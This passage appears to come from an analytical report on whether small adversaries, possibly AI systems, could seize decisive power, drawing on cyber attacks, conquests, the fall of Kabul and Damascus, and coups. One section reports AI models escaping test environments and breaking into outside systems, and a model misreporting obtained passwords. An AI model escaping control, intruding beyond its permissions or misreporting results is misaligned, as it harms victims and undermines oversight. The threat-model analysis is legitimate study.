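Healey thinks hacking may look weak because states have not been willing to take bigger risks. If so, the record mostly reflects their caution. Maschmeyer replies that a state that abandoned all restraint would still face the trilemma, and that aiming for more intense effects makes it worse.

The war in Ukraine supports Maschmeyer's argument. Russia was bombing Ukrainian power stations, so it had little reason to spare their computers, yet hacking added little to the bombing. But Russia has had reason to hold back against the United States and its European allies, and China has never used its most valuable access to hacked systems, so the war doesn't show what either could do to a richer country with more automated systems.

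Fear of retaliation probably explains some of the restraint, but that fear depends on the size of the attack. War on the Rocks reports that players in simulations, including national security experts, are unlikely to escalate in response to cyber attacks alone. That would make limited hacking fairly safe, which fits how common it is. Players might respond very differently to an attack that cut off water and electricity across a continent, especially if both sides had nuclear weapons.

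States also depend on the economy they would be attacking. Software that spreads by itself can easily return to the country that released it, as NotPetya did. North Korea's WannaCry infected computers at Russia's interior ministry and at petrol stations in China, North Korea's main trading partner. China sells goods to the countries whose infrastructure it has hacked, and would lose those customers if it wrecked their payment systems.

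North Korea is less restrained because it already lives under heavy sanctions and trades little. Its hackers have increasingly turned to theft. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Dubai exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That is about 5% of North Korea's annual income, which South Korea's central bank puts at around $30 billion. UN experts investigated 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, with total losses of about $3 billion, and reported that the money helped to pay for the country's weapons programmes.

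The hackers got into Bybit through another company's software, which Bybit's managers used to approve transfers. The managers signed what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of a wallet. This kind of theft is possible within the limits Maschmeyer describes, because it needs only one target and a short period of control. Cryptocurrency also has no bank that can cancel a payment. In 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors link to North Korea ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank in New York. Banks stopped most of the payments, but the hackers got about $81 million.

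WannaCry made much less money, collecting only about $140,000 in ransoms despite the damage it did. A British researcher slowed its spread within hours by registering a web address he found in its code.

North Korea's choices are better evidence of what hacking does well than of how hard it would be to gain decisive power. Its government wants to survive and has shown no sign of trying to rule the world. It also needs other people to keep trading cryptocurrency, since the stolen coins would otherwise be worthless. Bybit stayed open after the theft and kept paying out customers' withdrawals.

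### Does AI loosen the trilemma?

AI systems could make hacking faster by finding flaws and writing code that human experts would need months to produce. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes this as possibly the first documented large cyber attack without substantial human involvement. According to Anthropic, the group attacked about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Using Claude made the attack faster but somewhat less reliable, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

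In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested advanced AI models on simulated networks. The strongest could carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, and this ability was improving quickly. Sandworm needed more than a year to learn how to operate Ukraine's grid controls, so saving even a modest amount of time at each stage could matter a great deal.

A test on a simulated network cannot measure control in Maschmeyer's sense, because the network contains only what its designers put into it. Its equipment may not have undocumented quirks like the reversed addresses in Kyiv. It has no engineers who can drive to a substation and restore power by hand, and no bystanders in 64 other countries whose governments might impose sanctions. The test usually ends when the model reaches a chosen machine or file, before it would have to use that access to control anyone. High scores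 are good evidence that models can break in quickly, but hardly any evidence that people would obey the intruder.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Small Wars Journal reports that Anthropic then found three cases of its own models entering other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents confirm that AI systems can get past real defences. They also suggest that a state using such systems could lose control of them, as Sandworm lost control of NotPetya. An AI system acting on its own behalf wouldn't have this problem in the same form, but its victims could still disconnect their computers. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and disclosed it within days.

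Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers map networks and direct large operations, and to help defenders detect them. Healey doubts that the benefits will be equal, because few organisations can afford the best defences. His point is strongest for small companies and local utilities. If he is right, damage will become easier to cause and more common.

The fallback systems that protected Ukraine don't depend on better software. The Blavatnik School of Government observes that societies mostly avoid leaving human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but every aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Companies and governments could lose these protections if they removed manual controls to save money. An attacker could then cause longer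 blackouts and more deaths, but it would still need people to follow its orders if it wanted to govern.

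## When have small outside groups taken over a state?

A few small groups of outsiders have taken over states, sometimes within days, though state hackers have not. The best-known cases are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, the Taliban's return to Kabul in 2021 and the rebel capture of Damascus in 2024. These cases are the strongest evidence from human adversaries for the low-bar claim, because the winners appeared much weaker than the states they overthrew.

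### Three conquests in the 16th century

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it is attacking, and only a moderate lead in technology and diplomacy. He was responding to the view that a would-be ruler of the world must first become stronger than everyone else combined.

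Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. Then he had to leave to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own that a governor had sent to arrest him. He won, and the force's survivors joined him. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and defeated 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

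Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised peace, ambushed Atahualpa at their first meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards continued to rule through puppet emperors, fought one another, and did not secure the whole empire until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons.

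Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons can explain all this. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the conquerors also relied on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, while the conquerors' opponents had never met anyone like them. He infers that an AI could take over without godlike technology if it had a similar advantage in cunning.

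He was not a historian and had relied on encyclopaedia articles. Most of his figures hold up, but some details need correcting:

| Kokotajlo's account | What historians generally report |
|---|---|
| Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses | He reached Yucatán in February and the coast near Veracruz in April, with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses |
| Tenochtitlan had more than 200,000 people | Estimates range from about 50,000 to more than 200,000 |
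| The final assault came in May 1521 | A siege began in late May and lasted until 13 August |
| Pizarro killed Atahualpa's retinue with a volley of gunfire | He had very few guns, and horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing |
| Afonso completed his plan by 1513 | He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, failed at Aden in 1513, and secured Hormuz in 1515 |

The size of the native armies is the least certain figure, because nobody counted them and the chroniclers who reported it had reasons to exaggerate. The essay puts Cortés's first force at about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops, but its figures for the final battle give a ratio between one in 160 and one in 600.

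### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Kokotajlo was most troubled by the objection that European diseases, rather than European skill, destroyed the American empires. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor within weeks. In Peru, an epidemic that many historians think was smallpox had probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death set off the civil war between his sons.

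In reply, he pointed out that Afonso won in Asia without any help from disease. He also argued that if a force with a small advantage conquered a region originally 10,000 times stronger, and disease had first cut the region's strength by 90%, the force still beat an enemy 1,000 times stronger, which is almost as remarkable. Matthew Barnett, one of his critics, answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population, because an empire that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and may be unable to act together at all.

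Kokotajlo was persuaded to add a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew it, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct. The order of events in Mexico partly supports him. Cortés had captured one emperor and allied with Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, before the epidemic began. But the epidemic struck while he was recovering from defeat, so it may well have determined whether he could come back.

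The native allies are a bigger problem for the argument. If Cortés had 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies at the siege, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of his army. Historians such as Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall describe the war largely as one between native states, in which the Tlaxcalans and others had their own aims. On this view, the Aztecs lost to a coalition about as large as their own army, which the Spaniards ended up leading.

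Kokotajlo accepts that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, and draws the lesson that a small group can win by getting much larger groups to fight for it. This is a fair account of how the Spaniards won the war, but it explains less well how they kept what they had won. Cortés's band needed the Spanish empire to complete the conquest, because the Tlaxcalans were far too numerous for a thousand men to hold down. The Tlaxcalans lost their independence gradually, as Spain shipped over settlers and officials and repeated epidemics killed most of the native population.

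The last objection is that famous conquerors are a biased sample. Kokotajlo replies that three such successes from one small corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be luck, and that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. But several expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the southern United States from 1539, founded no colony, and died there. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor for the Spanish to capture, resisted Spanish rule for centuries. In 1521 a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from a base near present-day Hong Kong.

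The successes and failures suggest that the conquistadors did best where one ruler already collected tribute from many resentful peoples, because they could seize the ruler and recruit his subjects. Restall notes that Spanish expeditions routinely captured the local ruler, which supports Kokotajlo's point about experience. But the method works only where there is already a functioning state and people who want it to fall.

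### Afghanistan, 2021

After losing power in 2001, the Taliban spent 20 years fighting the government that replaced them. In February 2020 the United States made a deal with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, without including the Afghan government in the talks. In April 2021 President Biden confirmed that all US troops would leave by September.

On paper, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police. The real number was lower, perhaps much lower, because commanders collected pay for men who did not exist. UN monitors estimated that the Taliban had between 58,000 and 100,000 fighters. The government also had an air force, and the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan security forces.

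The Taliban began their offensive in May 2021 and held about half of Afghanistan's district centres by late July. On 6 August they took their first provincial capital, Zaranj. Nine days later they entered Kabul as President Ashraf Ghani fled abroad. Shortly before, American intelligence officials had reportedly warned that the city could fall within 90 days, an estimate then considered pessimistic.

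Many Afghan units surrendered without a fight. Since early 2020, Taliban commanders had been offering money, safe passage and letters of pardon to garrisons that gave up their posts, often through village elders. Isolated posts ran short of food and ammunition, and the air force could not resupply them once the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft had left. About 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war, so cowardice does not generally explain the surrenders. The US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the US decision to withdraw was the single most important cause of the collapse.

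The Taliban also had a patron in Pakistan, which sheltered their leaders and let their wounded fighters recover on its territory, though its government denied supporting them. This refuge mattered more than Pakistan's weapons because it let the Taliban survive years of defeats.

### Syria, 2024

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) governed most of Idlib, a province in north-western Syria with about three million people, many of whom had fled other parts of the country. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had fought for al-Qaeda in Iraq and founded its Syrian branch. From 2017 his group supported a civilian administration in Idlib, taxed trade across the Turkish border, and trained its fighters in a military college.

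On 27 November 2024, HTS and its allies attacked government positions west of Aleppo. They took Aleppo, Syria's second city, within about three days, and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December rebels entered Damascus, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow. The offensive took 11 days to end his family's rule, which had begun in 1970.

HTS had an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, and allied groups added more. Assad's armed forces had roughly 170,000 members on paper. Many were conscripts whose monthly pay bought almost nothing, and Assad ordered a 50% pay rise only after Aleppo had fallen. The rebels promised amnesty to soldiers who laid down their arms. Whole units took off their uniforms and went home, and about 2,000 soldiers crossed into Iraq.

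Assad nearly lost the civil war in 2015, but Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah saved him. By late 2024 the war in Ukraine was taking up most of Russia's air power, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. Turkish soldiers in Idlib had helped keep Assad's army out since a ceasefire in 2020. Turkey denied directing the offensive, but the offensive would have been much riskier without those years of protection.

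### Why armies stop fighting

A soldier in a failing army has to guess whether his side will win. If he fights on and the government survives, he keeps his pay and avoids punishment for desertion. If he fights on and the government falls, he may lose his life or his freedom, although he could have surrendered. Let *B* be what he gains by having fought if the government survives, *L* what he loses by having fought if it falls, and *p* the probability he gives to its survival. He does better to fight on if

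*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* and *L* are equal, a soldier fights as long as he thinks the government is more likely than not to survive. An amnesty offer makes surrender safer, so he loses more by refusing it. If that doubles *L*, he needs to be 67% confident that the government will survive. If the government also stops paying him and *B* falls by half, he needs to be 80% confident. The attackers in Afghanistan and Syria made surrender more attractive, while the departure or distraction of a patron lowered the soldiers' confidence.

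Each soldier's confidence also depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this general problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as the example. The same reasoning applies to an army of 100 garrisons in which the first will surrender whatever happens, the second once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. The first surrender sets off all the others. But if only the second garrison were different, waiting for two surrenders instead of one, the first would give up and nobody would follow.

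These two armies would look almost the same to a spy or a general, though one would collapse in a week and the other would be barely affected by the attack. This similarity helps explain why American intelligence misjudged Kabul and why Assad's fall surprised nearly everyone. An institution can be weaker or stronger than its budget suggests. The attackers can win by convincing enough soldiers that others are about to give up, even if they could not beat the whole army.

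The theory also fits the older conquests. Towns around Tenochtitlan joined Cortés in early 1521 as they came to expect an Aztec defeat, and each town that switched sides gave the next more reason to expect it. The Iraqi army disintegrated in a similar way at Mosul in 2014, when Islamic State took the city with a force a small fraction of the garrison's size.

But an attacker cannot count on a collapse. In February 2022 Russia sent columns towards Kyiv, apparently expecting the Ukrainian state to give way, with far more force than HTS or the Taliban ever had. President Zelensky stayed in the capital, Ukrainian units fought, and each day they held gave others more reason to hold. Ukrainians also had little reason to think they would be safe under the victors. Such fear lowers *L*, because surrender then seems dangerous too, and it would be justified if the attacker were a terrorist group that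 wanted to destroy their society.

### What the winners had and al-Qaeda lacked

The Taliban and HTS held land where they could train, tax and make mistakes before the campaigns that brought them to power, while al-Qaeda depended on the Taliban for its land. The Taliban and HTS each wanted to rule only one country, which gave soldiers, elders and neighbouring governments something to bargain over. An Afghan officer, for example, could surrender to the Taliban and go home to his village, but bin Laden had no comparable offer for an American officer.

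The groups that won also had the protection of foreign governments and were fighting opponents who had lost their own foreign protectors. Al-Qaeda directly attacked the United States, the strongest foreign patron. Islamic State held plenty of territory, but its claim to rule every Muslim made it an enemy of all the states that might have protected it.

Both winners limited their aims only over time. Al-Sharaa broke publicly with al-Qaeda in 2016, later suppressed its loyalists in Idlib, and said he had no interest in attacking the West. The Taliban promised in the 2020 agreement not to let al-Qaeda use Afghan territory to threaten the United States. They did not fully keep their distance from the group, whose leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was in a house in Kabul when an American drone killed him in July 2022. But they have not tried to conquer their neighbours.

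The rewards for al-Sharaa have been large. In November 2025 al-Sharaa, who had founded al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, became the first Syrian leader to visit the White House, as JNS's *Trump clears path for US military aid to Syria* reports. The United States lifted its broad sanctions that December. The Times of Israel's *Trump clears Syria to receive US military aid* reports that the United States withdrew its last troops from Syria in April 2026, took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in August, and declared it eligible for military aid in November. The American envoy for Syria, Tom Barrack, said the last decision was a step towards helping Syria fight Islamic State and al-Qaeda, among others.

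His hold on the country is less secure than these successes suggest. Brookings' *Assessing Syria's fragile transition* (2026) finds the transition "showing signs of strain". Lister (2026), in *Syria Weekly*, reports a deadly Islamic State assault in the north-eastern province of Hasakeh at the end of November. In the same week, the government brought the prominent Kurdish leader Ilham Ahmed into parliament.

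Al-Sharaa probably had to narrow his aims to win. If he had still been promising a worldwide caliphate, Turkey could hardly have protected him, and the United States would have had a strong reason to stop him. This supports the explanation based on opposing coalitions, because a group faces fewer opponents if it gives up the ambition that frightened them. But its victory then no longer counts as an attempt at decisive power. Observers may class the group as a government instead of an adversary, which makes adversaries look less successful than they were.

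These cases weaken one version of the high-bar claim, that outsiders cannot take even a single state without matching its strength. Outsiders can do so if the state's soldiers have stopped believing in it. The low-bar claim needs more evidence because it concerns the whole world. In both modern cases, the collapse depended on great powers ignoring the conflict, leaving, or being busy elsewhere, and they could not ignore an attack on all of them.

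### Mali, where the army has not collapsed

JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, has used the same methods around Mali's capital, Bamako, but the outcome is uncertain. In September 2025 it began attacking fuel convoys to cut off the country's supplies. Mali has no coast, so nearly everything arrives by road from its neighbours' ports. According to Premium Times' *JNIM’s blockade tactics threaten West Africa’s trade corridors*, more than 2,000 containers for Mali were stuck in Dakar by late November 2025. The army responded with armed escorts, which brought in 200 to 300 tanker trucks a week.

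In April 2026, JNIM and its Tuareg separatist allies, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), attacked seven large cities and captured Kidal. JNIM then declared that nobody could enter Bamako, though its fighters let people leave. allAfrica's *Le blocus des jihadistes du JNIM s'installe peu à peu* describes more than 1,000 vehicles held up on one road less than 80 kilometres from the city. Some buses still reached the capital by driving around the blocked stretches.

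A blockade like this works partly through expectations, because everyone in the city can see the queues for fuel and wonder how long the government will last. The head of the junta, Assimi Goïta, did not appear in public for several days after the attacks, which raised doubts about whether he could remain in power, as Africanews' *Mali jihadists threaten to impose blockade on Bamako* (2026) reports. An FLA spokesman said that the government would fall "sooner or later". Russian paramilitaries of the Africa Corps, the junta's main foreign support, had withdrawn from Kidal. The authorities also arrested several serving soldiers while investigating the attacks. Afghan and Syrian garrisons had begun to give up under conditions like these.

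The Malian army did not follow them. Goïta went on television and declared the situation under control, Moscow reaffirmed its support, and the Russians stayed in the country. On 6 October the army and the Africa Corps re-entered Kidal. The armed groups told the Associated Press that they had left without a fight, partly because of Russian air attacks (*Mali says its forces have retaken the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal*, 2026). Unlike Assad and Ghani, who lost their patrons' help at the decisive moment, Goïta has so far kept Russia's support.

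JNIM has not given up either. In September it attacked a post at the edge of Bamako and sent explosive drones against a drone base at Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026). On 30 November it claimed three more attacks on army positions, two days after it began blockading the northern town of Tonka. allAfrica's *Série d'attaques jihadistes contre l'armée et au domicile de Youssouf Toloba* (2026) also reports that 2,444 Malian schools were closed in October 2026, up from 1,300 in 2020. These closures are a large loss of state authority, although no one has replaced the government in Bamako.

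Analysts disagree about whether JNIM wants to replace Mali's government. Before the April offensive, the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, thought the jihadists were squeezing supply routes rather than trying to take capitals, according to APA News' *Mali, Burkina Faso join ICG’s ten conflicts to watch for 2026*. Warner and Charles, in *Assessing African Jihadist State Takeovers*, quote one scholar who in November 2025 called a JNIM takeover "highly unlikely" at that stage. JNIM's base also leaves it poorly placed to govern the country, because most southerners speak Mandé languages and the group has been trying to extend its ties among them.

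By November 2026 the Crisis Group had changed its emphasis. Its new report, summarised in allAfrica's *International Crisis Group recommande des négociations* (2026), finds that the April attacks brought the junta to the brink of collapse and that JNIM now openly calls for the overthrow of the region's military governments. JNIM is also appealing to intellectuals and exiled politicians, which suggests it may hope to govern people who do not share its beliefs. The Crisis Group still thinks the governments are far from giving way, and that neither a quick collapse nor a military victory is the most likely result.

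JNIM has already made some of the compromises that helped the earlier winners. Under its pact with the FLA, the two groups are to run captured towns together, with the FLA in the stronger position, and judges from both sides are to settle disputes between them. In *Developments in the Sahel* (Rassler and Hummel, 2026), Wassim Nasr, a journalist who has followed JNIM for years, explained these terms and cautioned that it was not yet clear whether the two sides would apply them. *Victory for al-Qaeda’s Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe* (Nasrullah, 2026) rejects the comparison between JNIM and HTS in Syria. One clear difference is that al-Sharaa broke with al-Qaeda eight years before he reached Damascus, while the Crisis Group is still asking JNIM to do so, and to accept the institutions of a republic, in return for talks.

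## Do insiders succeed where outsiders fail?

Officers and officials who try to overthrow their own government succeed about half the time. Among the terrorist groups in the RAND data that ended for good, only about one in ten had its aims met. Most coup plotters have fewer fighters than the Taliban and less money than a large cartel, but they work inside the buildings they want to seize, and soldiers already obey them. If their position explains their success, the failures of outsiders are poor evidence of how an adversary would fare once institutions had let it in.

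### How scholars count coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. This definition excludes rebels, crowds and foreign armies, so their list contains only attempts by insiders. It omits Tanzania's overthrow of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, and the rebel capture of Damascus would not qualify either. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

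Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible coups and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives their updated count to October 2023 as 245 successes in 492 attempts, still about half. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to come, so these totals may change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts 472 successful and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%.

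These rates exclude plots that never became open attempts. Powell and Thyne leave them out because the press often misses them and because governments invent them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have acted. The Cline Center records 281 conspiracies, and counting them as failures lowers its success rate from 54% to 41%. Many more plots must have gone unrecorded. If there were three unrecorded plots for every open attempt, only about one plot in eight would succeed.

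Plots are also hard to distinguish from attempts. The Cline Center had to suppress one release of its data because it had mislabelled a single event as a conspiracy.

Holding power for a week is a low bar for success. General García Meza, whom Bolivia's cocaine traffickers helped to install, lasted just over a year, but his coup counts as much as one that brought decades of rule. Many winners do change more than who is president, though. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds a 42% chance of a new constitution after a successful coup.

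### Plotters choose their moment

About half of coup attempts succeed, and *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that this rate mostly reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward. Like a soldier deciding whether to fight on, they compare what they would gain by winning (*G*) with what they would lose by failing (*L*). A coup makes sense once their chance of success reaches *L* / (*G* + *L*). The success rate therefore does not mean that a typical government would fall to half of the people who might like to overthrow it.

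If plotters move as soon as their chances of success are high enough to justify the risk, their success rate stays near that threshold, however strong the government is. A stronger government makes them wait longer, so they make fewer attempts, but those attempts succeed about as often. A success rate of one half would then show only that plotters value winning about as much as they fear losing.

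The history of coups broadly fits. Attempts were never common and have become much rarer since the mid-1960s, while their success rate has gone up and down without a lasting decline. *Coups and regimes*, part of a doctoral dissertation, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about one for every 25 years of a country's history.

Capozza's argument weakens the comparison with terrorists. Terrorist groups often keep fighting when their chances are poor, so their failures enter the data, while a colonel who sees that his chances are poor makes no attempt and isn't counted. Some of the gap between success rates of one in ten and one in two therefore comes from waiting for better chances. But access makes waiting easier, because the colonel draws his salary and can see which of his colleagues are unhappy, while an outlaw has to spend the same years avoiding arrest.

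### A coup as a coordination game

A few hundred soldiers sometimes bring down a government that has tens of thousands. To explain why, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their politics had little to do with whom they backed. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers from dying for a lost cause.

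Suppose, for example, that two colonels, A and B, command the only garrisons in a capital. A would like the coup to succeed and B would like the government to survive, but both would hate to fight each other. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, but the structure is the one Singh uses.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
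|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the government** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both colonels back the coup, neither gains by changing sides alone. The same is true if both back the government. Either outcome can last, and the colonels' preferences do not determine which one they reach.

B's choice depends on what he expects A to do. Suppose he thinks A will join the coup with probability *q*. Joining is then worth *q* to B on average, and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *q*). B therefore does better to join if *q* is above two-thirds, even though he prefers the existing government. A will join if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will.

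This is why plotters hurry to the radio station, where they can tell every officer at once that the rest of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact", as Australian Outlook notes in its review. The Turkish colonel Talat Aydemir tried to seize power in 1962 and again in 1963. On the second attempt his cadets took Ankara Radio, lost it and retook it before the government cut the power. He wrote in his diary that he had lost because he could not control the radio, according to TRT World's *A brief history of military takeovers in Turkey from 1960 to 2007*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns American officials that they can also turn a shaky attempt into an accomplished fact by declaring a coup too early.

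Singh's hardest case is the Soviet coup of 1991, whose leaders had the support of the top of the armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic, had far fewer troops. In Singh's account, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

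The historian Danny Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. He points out in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely happened in Ghana, and that his data start only in 1950. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Both they and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, and support collapsed when the radio announced that he had survived. In February 1936, rebel officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some generals sympathised until the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down.

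The payoff example can include this kind of loyalty. If the government's survival were worth 10 to B instead of 2, he would join only if he were more than 91% sure that A would. Ideology matters a great deal here, but only by raising the confidence each officer needs before joining. It is uncertain whether ideology can do more. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that in Ghana in 1967 the plotters controlled the broadcasts and confused their superiors, yet loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

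Controlling broadcasts matters less than it used to. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation by video from a phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup.

### Rank, numbers and skill

Singh finds that a coup is more likely to succeed the higher its leaders' rank. A general can summon other commanders, tell them that the matter is settled and be believed, while a lieutenant has to convince strangers. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, covering 474 coups, find that senior officers are the largest group among the leaders, with middle and junior ranks making up a substantial share and civilians a small one. Rank improves the odds without deciding the result:

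| Leaders | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Top commanders and ministers | Turkey, 1971: the five most senior commanders forced the prime minister to resign with a memorandum read on the radio | Soviet Union, 1991: the plotters gave up after three days |
| Middle-ranking officers | Ghana, 1972: Colonel Acheampong took power while the prime minister was abroad | Turkey, 1963: Colonel Aydemir's cadets lost the radio, and a court later had him executed |
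| Junior officers | Libya, 1969: young officers under Muammar Gaddafi toppled the monarchy | Japan, 1936: lieutenants and captains led more than 1,000 soldiers, who deserted them |

Niger offers a closer comparison, because the same small unit was involved twice. In July 2023 the commander of the presidential guard detained the president. The army was much larger, but its leaders announced that they would support the coup to avoid bloodshed, much as B does when he expects A to join. In August 2026 other officers tried to overthrow the government that the guard had installed. The guard stayed loyal, according to the defence intelligence company Janes, and the government survived. The guard, which was small but stood next to the president, was on the winning side both times.

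Capozza builds this into his model, in which an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and extra people add nothing. That last assumption is probably too strong. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* reports that an elite unit ousted President Andry Rajoelina and took power in Madagascar in October 2025. Weeks of street protests had failed to remove him, and the soldiers did it within days of changing sides. But they changed sides because of the protests, so the crowd contributed indirectly to his removal.

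Skill is harder to separate from access, since officers who are good at winning over their colleagues tend to get promoted. The effect of access is also hard to separate from that of weak institutions. A student project, LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, found that the army's existing influence in government was the best predictor of a coup, more than six times as important as the next factor. That may be because access helps officers seize power, but it may equally be because governments too weak to keep generals out of politics are also too weak to resist a coup.

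On balance, access seems to explain more than numbers do. The plotters in Tokyo and Ankara led hundreds or thousands of armed men into the capital, which no terrorist network has done to a major state. They could do this because the men were already there and used to their orders. Like state hackers, officers also avoid much of the trade-off between secrecy and control, because meeting and giving orders is their job. But access does not make people believe that everyone else will obey, and the Soviet plotters failed because that belief was missing.

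### Leaders who dismantle checks from office

People who already run the government have the best access. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list because the person seizing power was the chief executive. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, from the same dissertation as the country-year figures, calls such events autocoups and argues that scholars should study them alongside coups.

Two elected presidents of Peru have tried to seize powers beyond their office. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori announced that he was dissolving Congress and suspending the courts. The army sent tanks into the streets to support him, and he stayed in office until 2000. In December 2022 Pedro Castillo made nearly the same announcement. The armed forces refused to back him, Congress removed him within hours, and the police arrested him that day. Both men had the full legal authority of the presidency,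 so the outcome depended on whether other people cooperated.

Slower methods need less help from the army. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 as a lieutenant colonel. The Strategy Bridge cites Singh's view that it failed, despite wide support, because the plotters sent a garbled message. Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and had a new constitution the next year. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. By then he had gained, without military force, far more power than a successful coup would probably have given him.

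Opponents of a slow takeover also have trouble coordinating. A judge or minister who resists alone loses his job, and a single act is rarely outrageous enough to make everyone resist at once. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines the related question of why a dictator's supporters let him gather power at their expense even when they are strong enough to push back.

A failed coup can also strengthen the leader it was meant to remove. Timoneda and colleagues argue that failed coups often lead dictators to concentrate power in their own hands. Something similar happened in Turkey under an elected president. After the failed coup of 2016, Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 he narrowly won a referendum that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president.

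Nobody can give a reliable success rate for leaders of this kind. Gradual takeovers have no agreed starting date, and a president who tests a limit and backs down usually looks like an ordinary politician.

### Giving AI systems access

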